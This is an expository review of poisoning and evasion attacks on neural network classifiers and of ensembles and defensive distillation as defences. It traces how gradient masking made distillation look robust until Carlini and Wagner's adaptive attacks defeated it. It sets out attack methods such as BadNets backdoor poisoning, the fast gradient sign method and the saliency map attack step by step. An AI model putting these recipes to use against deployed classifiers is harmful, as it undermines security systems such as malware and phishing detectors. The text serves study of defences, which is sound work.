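# Ensembles and Defensive Distillation as Defences Against Poisoning and Evasion Attacks on Neural Networks

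## Poisoning, evasion and defence by model design

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by kind of road sign, or files into harmless and malicious. An attacker can interfere with the examples it learns from or with the inputs it later receives. Defenders can filter both, or change how they build the classifier. Security guidance often recommends two such design changes. An ensemble combines the votes of several models. Defensive distillation trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network produced, instead of on plain labels.

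### The two attacks

A poisoning attack adds, removes or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes BadNets, a poisoning attack that Gu and colleagues demonstrated in 2017. They put a small patch on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor is behaviour of this kind, which an attacker plants by poisoning and which appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. It is hard to notice because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

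Other poisoning attacks need no trigger. Some degrade the model on all inputs, which usually shows up in routine accuracy figures. Others target a handful of chosen inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks as notoriously hard to defend against. The attacker may not control the labels of the poisoned data. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus software labels it.

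An evasion attack alters a model's input at test time, without interfering with training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. In a digital image, the change can be too faint for a person to see.

### What the attacker knows and may change

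Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much.

The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, which use the model's internal parameters, and black-box attacks, which do not. A black-box attacker may still send inputs to the model and read its outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker can also avoid queries entirely by training a substitute model, making adversarial examples for it and trying them on the target. These examples often work on the target too, a tendency called transfer, which matters a great deal for ensembles.

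How much the attacker may change is the budget. For poisoning it is normally a number or share of training examples. For evasion it is a distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the list of changes, one entry per pixel value. Three measures are standard:

- L0 is the number of entries of $\delta$ that are not zero, that is, how many values the attacker touched.
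- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

The measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Take a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 5-by-5 patch from black to white | 25 | 5 | 1 |
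| Every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Like the patch, a sticker changes a few pixels a lot, while faint noise changes pixels across the whole image slightly. A defence that withstands every change of L-infinity size 0.1 may therefore still fail against a single white pixel. None of the three measures tracks human perception closely. Cropping an image by one row shifts nearly every pixel and can produce a large distance under all three, though a person would hardly notice.

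### Logits, the softmax and gradients

For each input, a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_k$. The softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 5, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Because it exponentiates the logits, a modest lead for one class gives that class a probability close to 1.

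Training relies on gradients. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient tells the training program how the loss would respond to a small nudge of each parameter. The program nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. An evasion attack uses the same calculus with the roles exchanged. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and asks how the loss would respond to a small nudge of each *pixel*, then moves the pixels so that the loss rises. The simplest version, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, takes one step:

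$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss})$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss more, so the L-infinity distance is at most $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within $\varepsilon$ of the original if it has moved too far. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class. It can work on the logits directly, which matters when a defence has altered the behaviour of the softmax.

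### Ensembles and distillation

The models in an ensemble are called base models. Under majority voting, each base model predicts a class, and the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes. If seven of eleven base models predict "stop sign", the ensemble outputs "stop sign". Some ensembles average the base models' probabilities instead.

An ensemble may limit the effect of poisoning, depending on how the defender divides the training data. In bagging, each base model trains on a random sample of the data, so a poisoned example affects only the models whose samples include it. A stricter scheme splits the data into non-overlapping partitions and trains one base model on each. Each poisoned example can then corrupt only one vote, so the defender can use the vote counts to prove that a prediction would withstand a certain number of poisoned examples.

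The argument for ensembles is weaker for evasion than for poisoning. All the base models receive the same altered input, so the vote helps only if an input that fools one member fails to fool most of the others. Such inputs often transfer between models, because models that learn the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate one class from the next. An attacker with white-box access does not need to rely on transfer, since they can follow the combined gradient of all the members at once.

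Distillation means training one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs serve as soft labels, which are vectors of class probabilities. For a badly written 7, the soft label might assign 0.85 to "7" and 0.12 to "1", where an ordinary label would be just "7". Engineers commonly use distillation to compress a large model into a small one. Defensive distillation uses it for security. The student has the same design as the teacher, and the defender flattens the softmax during training by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. The phrase "distillation defence" now also refers to ways of stopping outsiders from copying a model by training on its outputs.

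### Attacks and certificates as evidence

Suppose researchers test a classifier on 1,000 images, with a fixed limit on how much an attacker can change each one. They want to know how many images the classifier will classify correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. They can seldom count these directly because there are too many permitted changes to try, but they can find upper and lower bounds on the number.

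Testing a classifier with an attack gives an upper bound on its robustness, because each success shows that one more image is not safe. If the classifier still gets 600 of 1,000 images right under attack, its true robustness is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that figure. Papers report this figure as robust accuracy, and it always depends on the attack used.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the stated budget can change a given prediction, so certificates give a lower bound on robustness. If 350 of the 1,000 images are correctly classified and have certified predictions, the certified accuracy is 35%, and true robustness is at least that high. In this invented example, true robustness is between 35% and 60%.

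Certificates also have limits. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, gives guarantees in L2 distance, usually for only part of the test set. Formal verification, which reasons mathematically about the network itself, requires a lot of computation and scales poorly. Neither kind of certificate gives a guarantee against an attacker who exceeds its stated budget or measures distance differently.

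The upper figure is misleading because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. One common reason is gradient masking, in which the defence hides the gradients that attacks follow but does not remove the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few grey levels before classifying. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the Fast Gradient Sign Method cannot use it to choose a direction. Changes large enough to cross a rounding threshold may still alter the classification. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth function when computing gradients, or can attack an unprotected copy of the network and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the defended one.

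An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. Only a failed adaptive attack is substantial evidence for a defence, and even then it gives only an upper bound on robustness. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen defences by designing an attack for each. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found in *MORA* that the leading attacks of the time could not reliably evaluate ensembles whose members had been trained to resist the transfer of adversarial examples between them, so a good score under a standard attack was especially weak evidence for these ensembles.

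Real attackers may seldom be so thorough, and a study of a commercial phishing detector by Apruzzese and colleagues offers some support for this. The detector is itself an ensemble of models that examine different aspects of a web page's image. Among 4,600 samples that it had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, without using gradients. But the sample leaves out any page that the detector confidently passed as harmless, where the best attacks would be. The techniques also fall outside the small L2 and L-infinity budgets of most laboratory tests, so a good result in those tests would not show that a defence stops them.

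### What official guidance recommends

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, endorses both designs in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). One of the report's 37 security controls is "Choose and define a more resilient model design". The report gives bagging as an example of an ensemble method that can reduce the impact of poisoning, and defensive distillation as a method that "may allow deep neural networks to better deal with evasion attacks". An annex lists techniques for implementing the control. Those for poisoning are bagging, weighted bagging and an algorithm called TRIM. The longer list for evasion includes defensive distillation, randomisation and several penalties that defenders can add to the training objective.

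ENISA words this control cautiously, but the evidence it cites is one-sided. It cites the 2016 paper that proposed defensive distillation but not Carlini and Wagner's paper on the attack that defeated it, although that paper appears twice in the same bibliography. The annex even lists gradient masking as a technique under a separate control on reducing the information that a model gives away, though the main text on that control warns that attackers have often succeeded with minimal information.

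On 31 July 2026, the American non-profit MITRE revised both relevant entries in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures. The entries now cover only "predictive AI", meaning classifiers and similar models as opposed to text or image generators. The entry once called "Model Hardening" is now "Predictive AI Model Hardening". It advises developers to design and train models that keep working on adversarial examples, and says that techniques "may include adversarial training, robust model architectures, defensive distillation, and certified robustness methods". Adversarial training means adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. An older version of the entry survives in *mitre atlas course of action*, a machine-readable copy from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. It named only "adversarial training or network distillation",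 the latter a less specific name for defensive distillation.

MITRE has renamed its "Use Ensemble Methods" entry "Predictive AI Ensembles". Under the new text, an ensemble's members should differ enough in architecture, training procedure, features or model family, and should be combined in a way that prevents an input that evades one model "from controlling the system's predictions". The stated purpose is robustness to adversarial examples, and the text does not mention poisoning, the threat for which ENISA recommends ensembles. Neither entry recommends testing against an adaptive attacker. MITRE gives that advice in a neighbouring entry on cleaning up inputs before classification, so the omission is unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with the problem.

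NIST's taxonomy is least favourable to distillation. Vassilev and colleagues list three classes of defence against evasion as having proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Each reduces accuracy or requires more computation. They include neither voting ensembles nor defensive distillation in that list, and in their account of evasion attacks they mention distillation as a defence against which the Carlini-Wagner attack "has been effective".

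The same document treats ensembles more favourably as a defence against poisoning. It lists training several models and combining their votes as a way to limit attacks that degrade a model's overall performance. The certified defences it names include Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains one base model on each partition of the data, and BagFlip, which combines bagging with random noise in both the training and test inputs.

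## Defensive distillation: the method and the first results

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed training a network on the softened predictions of a network with the same architecture, so that small changes to an input would have less effect on the output. They presented the method at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016. It defends only against evasion, and they left attacks on training to future work.

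### From compression to defence

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to imitate a large network or an ensemble that needed too much computation to deploy to many users. They argued that the large model's probabilities hold information that ordinary labels lack. For example, a good classifier gives an image of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. The small network learns from these probabilities which classes resemble each other.

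A confident teacher may give the wrong classes probabilities like one in a million or one in a billion, which have almost no influence on the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_k/T}}$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary softmax, which turns logits of 5, 2 and 1 into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At $T = 5$ the same logits become 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22, and at $T = 100$ they become 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same.

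Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large network's soft labels at $T = 20$, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train a student. After they corrected the student's bias against that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned about them only through the soft labels of other digits.

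Papernot and colleagues hoped that the same information would make a network harder to fool. They gave the student the same architecture as the teacher because they had no interest in compression. Their procedure trains the student on soft labels alone, whereas Hinton and colleagues got better results by also giving the correct labels some weight.

### The procedure

Defensive distillation has four steps:

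1. Choose a temperature $T$ well above 1 and train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with its softmax at that temperature.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature $T$, and record the probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train the student on the same images with the soft labels, also at temperature $T$.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and use it as the classifier. The teacher is no longer needed.

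Papernot and colleagues wanted a defence that would barely alter the architecture, keep the classifier accurate, add no delay at test time and work on altered inputs fairly close to the training data. Defensive distillation meets the architecture and speed requirements by design, because the distilled classifier has the same layers as an undefended one and does the same amount of computation. Its accuracy and the protection it gives had to be measured by experiment.

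### The theoretical case

The authors also gave three theoretical arguments, which they described as an initial step and not a definitive case.

They argued first that soft labels discourage overconfidence. With an ordinary label, the training loss on an image is $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Pushing $p_t$ closer to 1 always lowers this loss, even if the image is ambiguous. With a soft label $q$, the loss is

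$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

which is lowest when the student's probabilities $p$ equal the teacher's probabilities $q$. If the teacher gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the loss rises when the student becomes more certain than that.

By the same formula, an ideal student would be an exact copy of the teacher and just as easy to fool. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that the student should in theory converge to the teacher. They attributed its better behaviour to the limits of real training, which uses finite data and finds only an approximate solution. But they didn't explain why an imperfect copy should be more robust than the original rather than less.

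The second argument concerns the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how each output probability responds to a small nudge of each input value. Differentiating the softmax at temperature $T$ gives, in a slightly rearranged form,

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

If the logits stay fixed while $T$ rises, the probabilities become nearly equal once $T$ is large compared with the gaps between the logits. After that they hardly change, so the derivatives shrink in proportion to $1/T$, and small changes to the input should have little effect.

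However, the finished classifier runs at $T = 1$, where the factor $1/T$ does not reduce its sensitivity. The paper argued that training at a high temperature encodes the lower sensitivity in the network's weights, which stay the same when the temperature changes. It called this an intuition and said that "further formal analysis is needed". The argument also assumes that the logits stay the same size when the network trains at a higher temperature. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) soon showed that they do not.

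The third argument comes from learning theory. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model's loss on any input. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a stable method generalises well to new data if it also comes close to the lowest possible loss on its training data. Papernot and colleagues observed that, at a suitable temperature, replacing one training example hardly changes the teacher's soft labels. They concluded that the student should generalise well, but said they had not strictly proved that it generalises better than an ordinary network.

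This is the weakest of the three arguments. At a very high temperature, all soft labels are close to uniform whatever the teacher has learned, so their stability means little. Generalisation in this sense also concerns new images from the same source as the training data, while an attacker chooses images because the network gets them wrong. The paper itself gave a similar reason for not comparing the method with standard remedies for overfitting, which was that adversarial examples "are not a traditional overfitting problem".

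### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Papernot and colleagues trained one 9-layer network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Without distillation, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of its test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 80.95% correctly.

The attack was one that several of the same researchers had recently published. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assumed a white-box attacker who wants the network to output a particular wrong class. The attack, now usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes a few pixels by a large amount:

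1. For each pair of pixels, use the Jacobian to estimate how much brightening both would raise the score of the target class and lower the combined score of the others.
2. Among the pairs that do both, choose the one for which the product of the two effects is largest, and set both pixels to their maximum value.
3. Recompute the Jacobian and repeat until the network outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

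Against an undefended MNIST network, this succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average when it did.

In the distillation experiments, the attack could change at most 112 features, meaning individual input values. This limit came from a study in which people recruited online tried to name altered digits. They were correct 90% of the time when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, or about 112, and 71% of the time above that threshold. The experiments used the same limit for CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 input values, although the study had covered only digits.

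They took 100 test images from each collection and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. The table gives the success rate at some of the temperatures they tried.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
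| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At $T = 100$, only about 4 of the 900 attempts succeeded on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. The paper's text gives slightly different CIFAR-10 figures in one place (89.9% without distillation and 16.76% at $T = 20$), but the differences are too small to affect the pattern.

In the row for $T = 1$, the student also trained on soft labels, yet the attack succeeded almost as often as before on MNIST and more often on CIFAR-10. The protection appeared only as the temperature rose. This isn't a clean test of soft labels, because a confident teacher's probabilities at $T = 1$ are close to ordinary labels. The paper also reports a test with MNIST labels softened by hand, with 0.9 for the correct class and a small equal value for each of the others. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time,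 which the paper takes as evidence that the relative probabilities of the wrong classes matter. But the distilled network had also trained at a raised temperature, so the comparison can't show whether the protection came from those probabilities or from the temperature.

Distillation reduced accuracy only slightly. Across all the temperatures, it lowered accuracy by less than 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and by at most 1.37 on CIFAR-10. At some temperatures the CIFAR-10 network improved slightly, reaching 81.39% at $T = 20$.

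For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Papernot and colleagues next measured the gradients that an attacker would use. The average size of the gradient was above 0.001 for 4,763 images without distillation and for 172 with distillation at $T = 100$. It was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with it. They described this as a reduction by factors of up to $10^{30}$ and interpreted it as evidence that the network had become smoother.

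A $10^{30}$-fold reduction should have raised suspicion, because the $1/T$ argument accounts for a factor of only about 100 at $T = 100$. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent numbers below about $10^{-38}$ at full precision, so the gradient was effectively zero for most images. This points to gradient masking.

The paper also reports the average confidence of the distilled CIFAR-10 networks on the test images, measured as the probability of the predicted class and counted as zero when the prediction was wrong. The average rose from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$. Since the network at $T = 20$ classified 81.39% of the images correctly, it must have been almost completely certain of nearly every correct answer. This is surprising because defensive distillation is supposed to discourage overconfidence.

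Finally, they estimated robustness, which they defined as the average size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. On MNIST the estimate rose from 1.55% of the pixels without distillation to 13.79% at $T = 20$. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% of the input values to 2.56% at $T = 50$. Finding the smallest change would have required an exhaustive search, so they used the smallest change that their own attack made, which can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. The MNIST attack normally stopped at 14.29% of the pixels, and at $T = 20$ it almost always failed, so the 13.79% probably reflects that limit more than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

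### A second attack and a second domain

The original experiments used a single attack, and the paper describing them said that the method might still be vulnerable to others, including the fast gradient sign method. Papernot and McDaniel tested the method against that attack in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the attack, reports that one undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the images it produced, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

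Papernot and McDaniel repeated their MNIST set-up and let the attack change every pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that is easy to see. They attacked all 10,000 test images instead of a sample of 100. Without distillation, the attack succeeded 88.03% of the time. The success rate fell as the distillation temperature rose, to less than 1.5% at $T = 100$.

The new result showed that the defence also worked against an attack that changes every pixel moderately, rather than a few pixels a lot. But it fits poorly with the explanation that smaller gradients make the network safer. The attack uses only the *sign* of each gradient value, so shrinking every value by the same factor would not weaken it. More likely, many of the values had been rounded to exactly zero, which leaves the attack without a direction.

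Outside image recognition, the early results were more modest. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) describes a test on about 129,000 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. The classifier received a list of yes-or-no features for each app, such as whether it requests access to the camera. The researchers adapted the saliency map attack so that it could only add features, at most 20 per app, and only ones that would not break the app. The attack disguised about 64% of the malware that an undefended network of the chosen design had detected.

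With distillation, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time, and the lowest rate was 38.5%. The distilled networks also missed considerably more undisguised malware, which is a serious drawback in a malware detector. The researchers suggested further work on whether distillation could suit data like theirs, in which features are either present or absent, most are absent, and harmless apps far outnumber malicious ones. They could not say which of these properties had weakened the defence.

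### Why the method appealed

Defensive distillation was easy to adopt. A defender had to train two networks instead of one, but the final classifier ran as fast as before. The method could be applied to any feed-forward network (one in which information passes from input to output without loops) with a softmax output. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported attacks that defeated it, but they still described the initial analysis as very promising and noted that many earlier defences had failed or helped only marginally.

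The defender also did not need to generate adversarial examples. Adversarial training requires them, which takes computation, and its protection may depend on the attack that produced them. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, called not needing adversarial examples distillation's "most appealing aspect", though they conceded that newer attacks could evade the original version. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, makes the same contrast with adversarial training but concludes that defensive distillation is not enough on its own.

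Papernot and colleagues also claimed in the original paper that their defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model. They saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the distillation to exploit that knowledge, but they had not tested this with an adaptive attack. The attacks they used, the saliency map attack and the fast gradient sign method, both predated the defence.

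## How stronger attacks defeated defensive distillation

By July 2016, Carlini and Wagner had adapted an existing attack so that it made a distilled network output a wrong class of their choice for 96.4% of images. The defence's apparent protection had come from gradient masking.

### Why the gradients vanished

While a network trains at temperature $T$, its softmax receives the logits divided by $T$. The network still has to produce probabilities that fit its training labels, so it learns logits about $T$ times larger, which cancels the division. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1, which removes the division but leaves the logits large. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average of 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$, about 83 times as much.

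A two-class example shows what this does to the gradient. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap $g$ between the logits:

$$p_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Suppose an ordinary two-class network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than the other. The correct class then gets a probability of 0.9933 and the other class 0.0067. Training at $T = 100$ raises the gap to about 500, so at $T = 1$ the other class gets a probability of about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0.

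An attacker who wants any wrong answer tries to raise the loss, $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$. The derivative of this loss is $p_{\text{correct}} - 1$ with respect to the correct class's logit and $p_{\text{other}}$ with respect to the other logit. Both have a magnitude of 0.0067 in the ordinary network and are exactly zero in the distilled one. The gradient for each pixel multiplies these derivatives by the pixel's effect on the logits, so it is also zero in the distilled network and gives the attacker no direction in which to change the image. If the attacker divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, the gap between them returns to 5 and the gradient is no longer zero.

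In this example, the other class's probability rounds to zero when the gap exceeds about 104. At $T = 100$, that corresponds to a gap of about 1.04 in an ordinary network, or 74% confidence, so the gradient vanishes even for images that an ordinary network would classify with only moderate confidence. This explains why the distilled network in the original experiments was almost totally certain and had almost no gradient on most CIFAR-10 images.

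Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which is highest. If distillation did only this, the distilled network would classify every image exactly as an ordinary network does, and so would misclassify the same altered images.

### The July 2016 attack

Carlini and Wagner retrained the MNIST network at $T = 100$, the setting that had resisted attack best. It classified 99.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.4% for their undistilled network. They then looked at why the saliency map attack had succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts.

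The attack by Papernot and colleagues has two versions. One follows the gradients of the softmax output, which vanish on distilled networks. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner privately that they had used this version against distilled networks. The other, from their earlier paper, follows the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attributed this failure to the attack treating all logit changes as equally important. Raising a very unlikely class's logit from -100 to -90 leaves its probability at practically zero, yet the attack gives this change as much weight as a drop from 10 to 0 in the leading class's logit. They argued that distillation makes this flaw worse by enlarging the logits.

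If the version of the attack that uses logits fails against a distilled network, that network's logits must differ from an ordinary network's in more than scale. The attack ranks pairs of pixels by the product of two effects on the logits, so making every logit 100 times larger makes every product 10,000 times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The modified attack uses the softmax output but divides the logits by $T$ first. Carlini and Wagner also ranked pixels by the difference between the two effects instead of their product, and changed one pixel at a time instead of two, which made the search 768 times more efficient. The attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image by the paper's count. It also worked at other temperatures from 1 to 100.

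Against the undistilled network, the same attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The distilled network was therefore easier to fool with this attack, but Carlini and Wagner cautioned that the comparison was "not an entirely fair" one because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks. A fairer comparison matches each network with an attack that suits it. The unmodified attack succeeded 95.89% of the time against Papernot and colleagues' undistilled network, almost the same as the modified attack's 96.4% against the distilled one, although the two figures come from different implementations.

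### Three attacks that ignore the softmax

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner followed up with attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity distance, which are now standard tests for new defences. For a target class $t$, the L2 attack looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second penalises the image while any other class has a higher logit than the target. Because $f$ uses the logits directly, a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attacker finds a suitable value by repeated search. Setting $\kappa$ above zero makes the attack continue until the target class leads by that margin.

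The L0 and L-infinity attacks build on the L2 attack. For L0, the attacker runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, permanently restores its original value, and repeats until the attack fails. For L-infinity, the attacker penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. All three succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The table gives the average size of the change to the image when they chose the target class at random.

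| Distance | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" concluded that distillation gives "only marginal value" and that the L-infinity attack did about equally well on distilled and undistilled networks. This describes the MNIST results reasonably well, but the relative increases on CIFAR-10 were too large to call marginal. There, the average L2 change needed to fool the network was 82% larger with distillation, and the average L-infinity change was 77% larger. For the hardest target classes, both increases were proportionally similar or larger.

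In absolute terms, distillation only slightly increases the change an attacker needs to make. With distillation, an L2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by less than 3 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, compared with about 1.5 steps without it. A person would be unlikely to notice either change, and the attacker succeeds every time in both cases. The larger average may also partly reflect a harder search rather than a real increase in the change needed. The comparison seems to rest on one pair of networks per dataset, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary with retraining.

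The original case for the defence relied heavily on the finding that attacks failed more often as the temperature $T$ rose. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and saw the same trend with the saliency map attack. With their L2 attack, they found almost no correlation (-0.05) between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example. Raising the temperature had weakened the older attack without making the network more robust. They reported this test only for MNIST, so it doesn't show what caused the larger distances on CIFAR-10.

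### Adversarial examples from an undefended network

An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and relying on them to transfer. Carlini and Wagner expected an example to transfer more reliably if it fooled the first network by a wider margin, which they could control through $\kappa$. They first tested this on two undistilled MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The transfer rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and levelled off near 100% around $\kappa = 20$.

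When the second network was distilled at $T = 100$, the examples still transferred, but the rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. The distilled network required stronger adversarial examples, which is some evidence of a real difference between the networks. But an attacker can still produce these stronger examples by training an ordinary network on similar data.

Papernot, McDaniel and others had broken their own defence in a similar way. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that they recreated the distilled models and attacked them successfully with the fast gradient sign method under black-box conditions. They too attributed the result to gradient masking.

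### The puzzle of the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method fails on a distilled network because the gradients are zero. Carlini and Wagner reported that distillation remained effective against it even after they divided the logits by $T$, which should have fixed the problem, as it did for the saliency map attack. They said they could not explain the result.

The result is still poor evidence of robustness. When Papernot and McDaniel tested this attack on MNIST, they let it change every pixel by 0.3. Carlini and Wagner's own L-infinity attack needed an average of 0.18 on a distilled network, and 0.25 for the hardest target class. Typical images therefore had adversarial examples within the 0.3 limit that the simpler attack failed to find.

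Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) later explained part of the resistance in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They tried a targeted version of the method, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. With this version, the gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled models were as vulnerable as the others. The apparent protection also disappeared against examples transferred from another model.

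Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, explained why defensive distillation fails to stop targeted attacks. For a targeted attack, the derivative of the loss with respect to the target class's logit is $p_t - 1$. A distilled network gives the target a probability of almost 0, so the derivative is close to -1, where its magnitude is largest. The saturation that removes the gradient for an untargeted attack therefore leaves a strong gradient for a targeted one.

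They tested this on MNIST images of two randomly chosen digits, with a network distilled at $T = 30$. The fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version failed, while the targeted versions of both succeeded. With only two classes, moving away from one means moving towards the other, so all these attacks have the same goal. The adversarial examples therefore still existed after distillation, which had only kept the untargeted attacks from finding them.

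An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can run a targeted attack for each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input. Katzir and Elovici therefore went too far in concluding that defensive distillation gives complete protection against untargeted attacks.

Their analysis also doesn't explain why resistance remained after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$. It implies that the attack should have worked even without the division, because Carlini and Wagner's paper defines the method in its targeted form. The disagreement may come from differences in software. A program that computes the softmax first and then takes the logarithm ends up taking the logarithm of zero and can lose the gradient, while a program that combines the two steps keeps it.

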